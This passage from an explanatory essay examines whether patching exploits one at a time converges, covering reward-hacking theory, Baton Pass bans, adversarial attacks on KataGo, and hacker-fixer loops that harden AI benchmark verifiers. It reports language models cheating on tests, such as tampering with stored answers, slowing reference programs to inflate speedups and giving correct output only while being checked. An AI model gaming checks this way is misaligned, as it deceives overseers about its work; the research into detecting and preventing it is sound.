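Patching one exploit at a time works even less well when two patches undo each other. Rewarding survival makes players hide, and rewarding kills makes them fight recklessly. A designer who keeps switching between the two rewards will never finish, even though there are only two exploits. The designer needs a formula that discourages both hiding and reckless fighting, which Apex Legends' developers attempted in season 20.

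### Patches that create new exploits

Suppose each patch creates *m* new exploits on average. Patching 20 initial exploits creates 20*m* more, patching those creates 20*m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected number of patches is

20 + 20*m* + 20*m*² + … = 20 / (1 − *m*)

| New exploits per patch (*m*) | Expected number of patches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 100 |
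| 0.95 | 400 |
| 1 or more | No finite number |

These are averages, and chance matters most when *m* is close to 1. If *m* is exactly 1 and some patches create no new exploits, the process will eventually end by chance, but the expected number of patches is still infinite.

If *m* is above 1, the process may never end. Suppose 40 percent of patches create no exploits and 60 percent create two, so *m* is 1.2. Let *s* be the chance that the chain of patches starting from one exploit ends. It ends if the first patch creates nothing, or if it creates two exploits and both of their chains end:

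*s* = 0.4 + 0.6*s*²

The relevant solution is *s* = 2/3. Patching ends only if all 20 chains end, which has a probability of (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300.

A designer will rarely know *m* well enough to predict the workload. Suppose a studio reviews 40 old patches and traces 32 new exploits to them, which suggests *m* is 0.8. If new exploits arise independently, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.08. At the lower end, fixing 20 exploits would take about 42 patches, and at the upper end the studio has almost no chance of finishing. The true value is probably higher than the estimate because the studio counted only the new exploits that somebody found.

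A broad patch covers more variants of an exploit than a narrow one, but it changes more of the game and may therefore create more exploits.

### How long the search takes

A designer can patch only what somebody has found. Suppose ten exploits remain and players discover each one on average once per 1,000 hours of play, independently of the others. With ten left to find, the first discovery takes about 100 hours. The next takes 1,000 / 9, or 111 hours, and the waits keep getting longer. Finding all ten takes on average

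1,000 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2,930 hours

The last exploit alone takes 1,000 of those hours. The last three take about 1,830 hours, more than the first seven together.

A period with no newly discovered exploits is weak evidence that none are left. An exploit that players find on average once per 1,000 hours of play has a 37 percent chance of staying hidden for another 1,000 hours and a 5 percent chance of staying hidden for 3,000. If players find it on average only once per 100,000 hours, it has a 97 percent chance of staying hidden for 3,000 hours.

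Players of a popular online game can together log 3,000 hours within minutes, but the designer also has to learn what they find. Players may keep an exploit secret, as Fnatic did, so the relevant rate is how often somebody finds an exploit and then reports it or uses it where officials can see it.

### Estimating what the search has missed

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to estimate what a search has missed. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest can't count the species they haven't caught, but they can learn about them from the species they have caught only once. The more of those there are, the more likely the next insect is to be a new species. The paper applies this idea to fuzzers, programs that test software by generating huge numbers of inputs, and treats each kind of behaviour in the tested software as a species.

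The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

If 200 successful attacks on a game include 12 kinds seen only once, the next successful attack has about a 12 in 200, or 6 percent, chance of being a new kind. This estimate comes from the chance that an attack removed at random from the 200 is of a kind not found among the other 199, which is true of the 12 attacks that were the only ones of their kind.

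The estimate can also be used to predict the success rate after patching. Suppose those 200 successes came from 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 2 percent. The chance that the next attempt succeeds in a new way is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12 percent. Patching every known kind should therefore reduce the success rate to about 0.12 percent, if the patches create no exploits and attackers keep trying the same things. Real attackers, however, would probably abandon the patched methods and spend more time looking for others.

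A designer can use the method even before anyone has found an exploit. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that an error nobody has seen would be a new kind of behaviour. The chance of seeing any new kind is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error. But even a small chance per test can add up over many tests. According to Böhme, Google's testing service generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or at most about 200 billion per project if divided evenly. If each input had a one in 100 million chance of exposing an error, up to about 2,000 inputs per project would do so each day.

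The method assumes that earlier observations don't influence later ones. Fuzzers often break this assumption by building on inputs that triggered new program behavior. Böhme tested the estimate by running AFL, a fuzzer of this type, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimate was reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

A learning agent departs much further from the assumption, because training makes it repeat whatever earned the most reward. Its last 200 successful attacks might all use the same exploit. No kind of exploit would then appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even if the game contained many other exploits. Attacks from many separately trained agents, or from many players, would give a better estimate.

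### When the game or its players change

If a publisher keeps adding content, exploits may keep arriving as fast as the designer removes them. Suppose new content brings two exploits a month and a patch removes each one after three months. The game will contain about 2 × 3 = 6 exploits at any time, however many years the designer works. If each patch also creates 0.2 new exploits, 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 exploits arrive each month, and the average number in the game rises to 7.5. Faster patching lowers that average but can't bring it to zero.

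Players can also improve while the game stays the same. The code of Nintendo's Tetris had not changed for decades when the rolling technique made level 29 survivable. For learning agents, the equivalent is a longer training run, a better algorithm or a more capable model. Researchers can therefore patch every exploit that one agent finds and have to start again when they train the next.

### When an imperfect reward is always hackable

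In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove a result that might seem to rule out convergence for rewards altogether. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the agent receives in training. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

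J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy return but makes the true return worse.

In the theorem, a reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Doubling every reward or applying potential-based shaping produces an equivalent reward, so two rewards are "different" in this theorem only if they rank policies differently.

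The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state. Any two non-trivial rewards that aren't equivalent are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random.

An invented boat race shows why randomness matters. The table gives the expected returns of four policies.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
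|---|---|---|
| Race properly | 100 | 100 |
| Cut a corner | 30 | 70 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at the start, then race properly or stand still | 50 | 50 |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order, but the coin-tossing boat does better than the boat that cuts a corner under the true reward and worse under the proxy. Whenever two rewards place a policy at different points between the best and the worst, some mixture of the best and worst policies falls between those points, and the two rewards rank that mixture and the original policy in opposite orders.

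The coin-tossing boat has to remember the result of the toss, so that example doesn't cover policies that depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem for those policies with a longer argument. They also show that it still holds if the designer considers only policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

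Finite sets of policies allow exceptions. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will clean the attic rather than the other two rooms, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. A patch could add a reward of 1 for the bedroom. The robot has eight deterministic policies, one for each combination of rooms, and the two rewards would no longer rank any two of them in opposite orders. The proxy still wouldn't be equivalent to the true reward, because it ignores the kitchen.

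If the robot can also act at random, this exception disappears. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns 1.5 under the true reward but 0.5 under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues stated that, on any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner, meaning a second reward that is non-trivial and not equivalent to the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. With only two policies, a non-trivial reward must favour one of them, so two such rewards are either equivalent or hackable. An unhackable partner requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line.

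Under the theorem, a reward can be hackable without producing bad behaviour. Suppose the robot's proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. It is hackable over stochastic policies, yet the best policy under it is to clean all three rooms, as the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. But patches can't make a reward unhackable over all stochastic policies until it ranks every policy correctly, so a designer who wants convergence has to settle for less than full unhackability. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies or how hard the agent optimises, or find an approach that doesn't optimise a reward.

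The same limit applies to environment fixes when researchers train an agent in a simulator and use it elsewhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a simulator and the real environment rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same return, then some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in the real environment. This result again applies to the set of all stochastic policies.

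The same paper also bounds how serious the disagreement can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the probability of any outcome differs by at most δ between the simulator and reality. Then one policy can't beat another by more than about δ / (1 − γ)² in the simulator and also lose to it by more than that in reality, where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, that is 1 point out of a maximum return of 100. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.01 out of 10. A designer could stop fixing the simulator once this bound is small enough, although measuring δ in a complicated environment would be difficult.

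### Rewards and bans that leave nothing to play

A constant proxy reward can't be hacked, because every policy earns the same return and none can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A designer could end up with a constant reward by patching one exploit after another until every action earned zero, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case as trivial.

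Any test of whether patching is converging has to measure legitimate play as well as exploits, because banning every move in a tournament would also eliminate exploits. Counting exploits alone would make an agent that has stopped trying look successful, such as the racing car that stood still to avoid hitting walls.

Over-restriction can also build up slowly. Suppose each patch blocks 1 percent of the legitimate play that remains. About 78 percent is left after 25 patches, the number needed when *m* is 0.2, and about 37 percent after 100 patches, the number needed when *m* is 0.8. A designer should therefore measure how much legitimate play survives as well as how many exploits remain.

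### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the cycle of training an agent, finding its exploit and patching the reward. They call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the reward that a person wrote and adds a learned correction *g*:

repaired reward = original reward + *g*

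The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each step, based on the state before it, the action and the state after it. It starts at zero. The method also needs a reference policy, such as an older program or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record episodes played by the agent and by the reference policy.
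3. Ask people which episode they prefer in each pair.
4. Fit the correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

If the agent has found an exploit, people will probably prefer the reference policy's episodes to the agent's, and their comparisons then indicate which of the network's rewards to correct.

Fitting the correction means minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly it does:

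loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref measures how poorly the repaired reward predicts people's choices. The predicted chance that people choose an episode rises with its lead in total reward, and a lead of 2 points gives an 88 percent chance. L⁺ applies to pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and discourages any correction to either episode's reward. L⁻ applies to pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, and discourages corrections to the reward of the episode that people preferred. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the original reward agrees with more of the comparisons.

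In the invented boat race described earlier, looping earned 31.4 points and finishing earned 12.9. If people prefer finishing, the network could raise the reward for finishing by 20 points or lower the reward for looping by 20, and either change would fit that preference equally well. But raising the reward for finishing would add 20² = 400 to L⁻ before weighting, while lowering the reward for looping would add nothing. The loss therefore steers the network towards reducing the reward for the exploit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because exploits usually come from rewards that are too high.

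Lowering the exploit's reward also leaves the reward for untested behaviour unchanged, so the agent may try something new in the next round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a one-step game in which this method finds the best action after a single comparison. Comparing random pairs of actions would take *n*/2 comparisons on average, or 50 in a game with 100 actions. They designed the game to suit the method, so the result shows only how large the advantage can be.

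They then tested the method on four tasks with known exploits.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Give insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
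| Control self-driving cars joining a highway | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | 361 |
| Water tomatoes on a grid | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

The alternatives included learning a reward entirely from comparisons, learning a correction without the two extra loss terms, and training the agent to stay close to the reference policy. After two rounds, the repair method did much better than all of them on every task except traffic, where it matched the method that learned entirely from comparisons. It outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran the main comparisons between methods nine times with different random starting points. On every task except traffic, the repair method beat each alternative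 by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, and no alternative significantly beat it after the first round.

Learning the reward function from scratch created a new exploit in the tomato task. The true function rewards only the first visit to each tomato. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned function rewarded standing on any tomato square, so the agent stayed on one. This is the same fault as in CoastRunners, except that this reward function was learned instead of written by hand.

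A program, rather than people, made the choices in these experiments, because collecting thousands of expert judgments would have cost too much. It based them on the true reward, with some random errors. In the tomato task, performance suffered when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise, which would lower a judge's accuracy from 90 percent to 75 percent. The method also failed there when it started from a random reward, so it depends on a person having written an informative one. The reference policy mattered less, and a randomly initialised one worked almost as well.

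The insulin task shows that convergence depends on the strength of the search. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, the agents' performance eventually got worse. In the pandemic task, however, longer training improved results. The researchers recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair.

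### What the repair method guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy is the same in two consecutive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes the following:

- Each round finds the best policy for the current reward.
- The two extra loss terms fade away over time.
- People compare every episode the agent could produce with every episode the reference policy could produce, and there are finitely many of each.
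- People make no mistakes, and judge episodes by how far their decisions fall short of the best possible play.
- The repaired reward agrees with every comparison.
- The method uses no exploration beyond the agent and the reference policy.

All episodes must also start in the same state, but a designer can arrange this by adding an artificial first step.

If the policy hasn't changed, people compared its episodes with the reference policy's in the previous round, and the current reward agrees with those comparisons. The policy is optimal for the current reward, so each of its episodes scores as high as possible, and none of the reference policy's episodes can score higher. Since the reward agrees with people's judgments, they must have judged every one of the policy's episodes to be at least as good as the reference policy's.

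But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't prove that the repair method converges. Their theorem applies only if the policy eventually stops changing.

The same reasoning does support a weaker conclusion for a game with finitely many deterministic policies. If a policy is worse than the reference, the comparisons in the round when it appears rule it out as the best policy in any later round, so it can appear only once. Eventually, every new policy must be at least as good as the reference. This argument gives no useful limit on how long that takes, because even a game with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies.

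The guarantee also doesn't closely match the experiments. The simulated judges made errors, compared total rewards, and saw only a sample of episodes, and the training didn't necessarily find the best policy. A policy that does at least as well as the reference can still be poor if the reference is poor. At the point the theorem describes, the repaired and true rewards are unhackable only with respect to two policies, the agent's and the reference.

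The process can also stop too early. In an invented example, four routes have these values:

| Route | True value | Original reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B (the reference) | 5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 8 |

The agent first chooses A. People prefer B, so the correction lowers A's reward below 6. The agent then chooses C, which people prefer to B. The original reward already ranked C above B, so nothing needs correcting and the agent never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example in which the method settles on a policy that is better than the reference but worse than the best one.

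Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also analyse a version that sometimes compares other policies, choosing the pair whose comparison would be most informative. They prove that its total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. The proof requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features of an episode. This version was impractical for the four main tasks because it has to work out which policies could still be the best, so they tested it on three tiny random environments with 729 policies each. Over 50,000 rounds, the shortfall grew more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. However, they had to use a much smaller margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires, because with too large a margin the method would never have ruled out any policy.

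## What repeated patching has achieved

Several groups have patched the same game, program or test many times and published what happened. The councils that set Smogon's formats amended the rules of competitive Pokémon. Go researchers retrained the program without changing the rules. Developers of tests for language models rewrote the verifiers.

### Baton Pass in competitive Pokémon

In a Pokémon battle, a player can raise a Pokémon's statistics, such as Speed or Attack, but these boosts normally disappear when it leaves the field. The move Baton Pass replaces the user with a teammate, who keeps the boosts. Numquam Vincar writes in *Baton Pass in ADV Ubers* that losing boosts on switching is one of the main things that keeps boosts balanced, and that Baton Pass gets around it. Several Pokémon can each add a boost and pass on the total until one is too strong to stop.

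Smogon has separate formats for each generation of Pokémon games, so the move has several histories. In the formats for the third generation, from the early 2000s, the councils mostly banned specific combinations. *Baton Pass in ADV Ubers* describes a ban involving Ingrain, a move that prevents opponents from forcing a Pokémon off the field, as the original restriction. *SpeedPass in ADV OU* lists six restrictions in that generation's standard format:

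- The Pokémon Smeargle can't use Ingrain.
- Baton Pass can't appear alongside Block, Mean Look or Spider Web, which trap an opponent (three separate restrictions).
- A further restriction covers Soundproof, an ability that blocks sound-based moves.
- A "One Boost Passer Clause" limits how many Pokémon on a team can pass boosts.

Players could still pass Speed, and they kept arguing about it. The council was reluctant to add another complicated clause and preferred to ban Baton Pass entirely, or at least to stop players passing Speed.

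In *Baton Pass v12*, one player finds a problem with each of the narrower options. Limiting each team to two Pokémon with Baton Pass wouldn't fix anything. A limit of one might work, but many ordinary teams already had two. If players could no longer pass Speed, a team could still build up defensive boosts on Mr. Mime, which is fairly fast anyway.

The council for fourth-generation games limited Baton Pass in two ways. According to *DPP Baton Pass*, a Pokémon could no longer use the move "in conjunction with a boost in speed + another stat", and a team could have only one Pokémon with the move. The team-building software enforced the first limit, so nobody had to judge violations during a battle.

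On 14 July 2015, *Baton Pass Clause* (Dell, 2015) announced a similar rule for four sixth-generation formats. With various exceptions, a Pokémon with Baton Pass could not also have both a move that raised Speed and another that raised a different statistic. Under a rule like this, one Pokémon can still pass Speed to a second, which then adds another boost. Players raised this problem in *Uncompetitive Strategies*, a discussion of such limits, and one proposed barring a Pokémon that had received a boost from raising its statistics further.

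The sequence ended with an outright ban on Baton Pass in the standard format for Pokémon Sun and Moon, which came out in 2016. The council had already revised the restrictions once on its own authority. According to *Why is Baton Pass banworthy?*, it then banned the move without the usual test and vote among players, because it had heard plenty of opinions and didn't expect a vote to produce a surprise.

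Banning Baton Pass removed every exploit that depended on it, including undiscovered ones. The ban also removed legitimate uses. In the third-generation format, for example, the move was the only reliable way to switch Pokémon without losing momentum. The ban indicates that the council had given up on narrower rules, but not how many exploits remained under them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

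In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and this adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own. KataGo didn't detect that the ring was in danger, and the adversary captured it.

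The rules of Go were working as intended, so KataGo needed the fix. Its developer started 0.08 percent of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions containing such rings. The patched program never lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the patched program. One used a variant of the ring and won 65 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities (called visits) per move. Another got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, although KataGo is superhuman at 64. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which beat the May version in 56 percent of games, even at 65,536 visits.

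They also tried a more systematic method with nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18 percent of its practice games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. With moderate search, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones.

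The final defender still lost many games to the ninth adversary, which had trained against it, and to a new adversary that had never played the earlier defenders.

| Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| New | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

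The patches helped. The new adversary almost never won once the defender searched more deeply, whereas the original adversary had beaten the unpatched KataGo 97 percent of the time with 4,096 visits of search.

The 5 percent figure may understate how much compute the attacks needed, because the defender's total appears to include all the compute KataGo had used to learn Go. During the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. Defending against a known attack took little compute, but the defence did not carry over well to the next attack.

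The new adversary used rings, as did all the adversaries from the nine rounds. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences and find all the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the neural network apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general pattern.

A different kind of neural network didn't help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network, and an adapted adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter such positions. They suggest training against many more attacks or more varied opponents.

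### Patching verifiers with a hacker and a fixer

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the patching of verifiers. Two of the researchers had also worked on ImpossibleBench, which tested whether models cheat on programming tasks that have no honest solution. The new method uses three language-model agents:

1. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round, and the process ends if none of them succeeds.
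2. A fixer rewrites the verifier to reject the successful exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The hacker can read the verifier's code, but the models that later take the test can't. This access may let a weak hacker find exploits that a stronger model might discover without it. Fixers working on different tasks also share their patches.

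Zhong and colleagues tried the method on KernelBench, where a model writes small programs for graphics processors and the verifier checks whether they are correct and measures how much faster they run than a reference program. In one exploit, the hacker slowed down the reference program. Because the score was a ratio of the two running times, this produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

To evaluate the patches, they collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, make 133 attacks based on them and 49 without hints. The table shows how many attacks passed at different stages and whether the verifier still accepted honest solutions. The researchers loosened the "relaxed" versions after the process ended.

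| Verifier | Hinted attacks passed | Unhinted attacks passed | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 5, unrelaxed | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 8, unrelaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 11, unrelaxed | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
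| Round 13, unrelaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unrelaxed patches usually rejected every honest solution. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save effort. This solution didn't use the standard method for submitting custom code, so a patch could block that method and still pass the check. In round 11, a fixer tested its own work, noticed the problem and narrowed the patch, but then undid the repair by copying the broad version back from the other tasks.

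After the run, the researchers showed a fixer that honest solutions were failing and had it loosen two of the defences. Honest solutions passed again, and the looser defences let no additional attacks through in the later rounds.

The loosening also seems to explain why attacks succeeded more often in round 5. Before the change, only 5 percent of the hinted attacks passed that round's verifier. The two overly strict defences must have been blocking most of the others. By round 8, the fixers had added enough other defences to make those two unnecessary.

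The 0 percent result applies only to attackers who could not adapt, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same submissions against every version of the verifier. Patching had also not converged, since the hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds.

A weaker version of the method, in which the hacker couldn't read the verifier and the fixers didn't share patches, stopped much too early. The hacker could find no more exploits after two rounds, but 52 percent of Gemini's hinted attacks still passed. Attacks by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded as often as they had against the original verifier.

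### Mixed results on Terminal Bench

The same method was less effective on Terminal Bench, a collection of varied tasks that a model performs by typing commands. Zhong and colleagues patched 77 tasks, this time with a language model as the solver. The success rate fell from 50 to 39 percent for attacks based on eight strategies that people had proposed, and from 39 to 17 percent for attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints.

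The share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted also fell, from 76 percent to 65 percent. In a task about repairing a statistical program, for example, the fixer added a check that compared calculations with a reference. The check stopped models from faking success, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula. The solver could confirm that at least one honest solution still passed, but not that all of them did.

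Some faults can't be fixed in the verifier. One task requires a model to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from where the verifier runs, this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### Separating the verifier from the model

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) published an improved method in October in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Before any patching, they move the verifier into a separate sandbox and copy over only the files a solution is supposed to produce. A model then can't tamper with the verifier directly, but it can still submit misleading files.

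They also check each patch more thoroughly. A reviewer looks for patches that change what the task requires. The patched verifier has to accept a set of known honest solutions, and a solver has to complete the task from scratch. In one task, the patched verifier accepted all 11 known solutions but rejected a new one that needed an extra file, so the fixer allowed that file.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, patched 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows how often attacks by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded at each stage. Unlike in the June study, Opus made new attempts against each version.

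| Stage | Unhinted attacks | Attacks with public hints | Attacks with sight of the verifier | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated, before patching | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Round 2 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Round 5 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Round 10 | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Round 15 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

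About two-thirds of the fall in unhinted attacks came from the separation, before anyone had patched an exploit. The first five rounds of patching then removed another 17 percentage points, and the last ten removed only one more.

Separation hardly affected attacks by a model that could read the verifier. Patching reduced these attacks further, and they were still declining at the end. But 63.1 percent of attempts succeeded after 15 rounds. Opus broke 71.6 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

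Zeng and colleagues also compared patching one exploit at a time with patching many together. To patch many together, the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated version of a task, and the fixer then made a single repair. With the same checks on honest work, 83.3 percent of attacks made with the verifier visible still succeeded. Without the checks, 72.5 percent succeeded, but the verifier accepted fewer honest attempts. Repeated patching therefore worked better but cost about six times as much, at $1.45 per task instead of $0.24.

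A KernelBench task shows why the repeated search helped. The hacker first tampered with the stored answers. After the fixer protected them, the hacker submitted a program that gave correct results while the verifier was checking and wrong, quickly computed ones while it was timing. The fixer made the verifier check the timed results as well. Because the input never changed, the hacker's next program calculated the correct answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied a new input for every run, and the next three attacks failed. An attacker working only against the original verifier would have had no reason to try the later exploits.

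On 53 KernelBench tasks, repeated patching cut the success rate of Opus's attacks from 93.1 percent to zero when it had no hints, but only from 98.1 to 81.1 percent when it could see the verifier. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, the success rate fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent without hints and from 98.9 to 74.2 percent with the verifier visible.

Across all three collections, Opus found exploits in 295 tasks without hints before patching. In 201 of those tasks, it found none in three attempts after patching. But an exploit that works in one attempt out of five would go unnoticed in three attempts about half the time.

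Even the number of vulnerable tasks before patching is uncertain. Zhong and colleagues counted 323 vulnerable tasks out of 1,968 in an audit of five collections, while Zeng and colleagues counted 409 out of 1,860. Both teams report 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models. For the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, Zhong's team put the share of vulnerable tasks at 15 percent, and Zeng's team put it at 53 percent.

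### Screening before training

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, screened its coding tasks before using them to train its latest language models, which were scored on the code they wrote. Its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) says that models often exploited these tasks by finding a published solution on the internet or in files left on the computer. The developers deleted the leftover files, restricted network access and then had a "hack agent" look for other ways to cheat. It found many that they hadn't seen or prevented. They kept patching the tasks and rerunning the agent until it couldn't exploit any of them.

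This meets the definition of convergence, but only for exploits the hack agent could find. During the training that followed, the developers kept auditing the models' attempts and still found exploits. The share of attempts confirmed as exploits stayed below 2 percent, but each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so even a rate of 1 percent would mean about 250 exploits per step.

Besides the screening, Xiaomi used a grader that compared attempts at the same task and set the reward to zero when it confirmed an exploit. This penalty discouraged the models from repeating exploits that the grader recognised, so the 2 percent figure may be low partly because of it. The figure also excludes any exploits that the grader missed.

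### A hundred rounds of simulated regulation

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, patched rules written in ordinary language. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them based on real regulations that were later amended because of loopholes. They removed those amendments and trained a language model to score well under the older rules.

In each round, the model proposes plans, and a second model works out their consequences and scores them. Nobody tells the first model to look for loopholes. When one of its plans exploits a loophole, the system adds a sentence to the rules that forbids it, and later plans that break that rule score zero.

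After ten rounds, the model's plans had exploited 61 percent of the weaknesses that the real amendments addressed. Liu and colleagues found that the same number of plans from the untrained model, without any patches, covered 54 percent, so training wasn't responsible for all of this result. The loopholes were public knowledge, and the model may have read about some of them before the experiment. A single plan can also count for several amendments, as when one plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine out of ten.

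Liu and colleagues extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds.

| Setting | Different loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the highest score | Plans still allowed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

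Most of the highest scores came early, so the patches may have made the remaining loopholes less valuable. But the model kept finding more until the end. Its later plans often repeated the same trick in words that complied with the latest patch, because the patches tended to forbid the visible form of an exploit without removing its cause. The number of different loopholes therefore depends on how similar two must be to count as one.

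In four settings, none of the model's plans were allowed in the last round. The patches may have been blocking the remaining exploits, or they may have become so restrictive that hardly any plan could comply. Liu and colleagues' procedure doesn't include a solver to check whether an honest plan can still succeed, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

They also tested different penalty sizes by multiplying the points deducted for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but even at 20 times the original size it rediscovered most of the historical ones. The penalties applied to outcomes such as having an account suspended, which a good loophole avoids, and as with tournament bans, a larger penalty deters little if it rarely applies.

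The simulations leave out most of what real regulators do. A language model judged the plans, and another step turned them into short patches, with no courts, investigators or public pressure. When Liu and colleagues checked parts of the system against human judgment, people accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's readings of what a plan involved and agreed with 93 of 100 decisions about whether a plan matched an amendment. The researchers present the simulation results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of economic damage.

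### Why the results differ

| Case | What was patched | Who searched | Rounds | Exploits left | Effect on legitimate play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton Pass, Sun and Moon | Rules | Players | At least one revision, then a ban | None using the move | Lost every use of the move |
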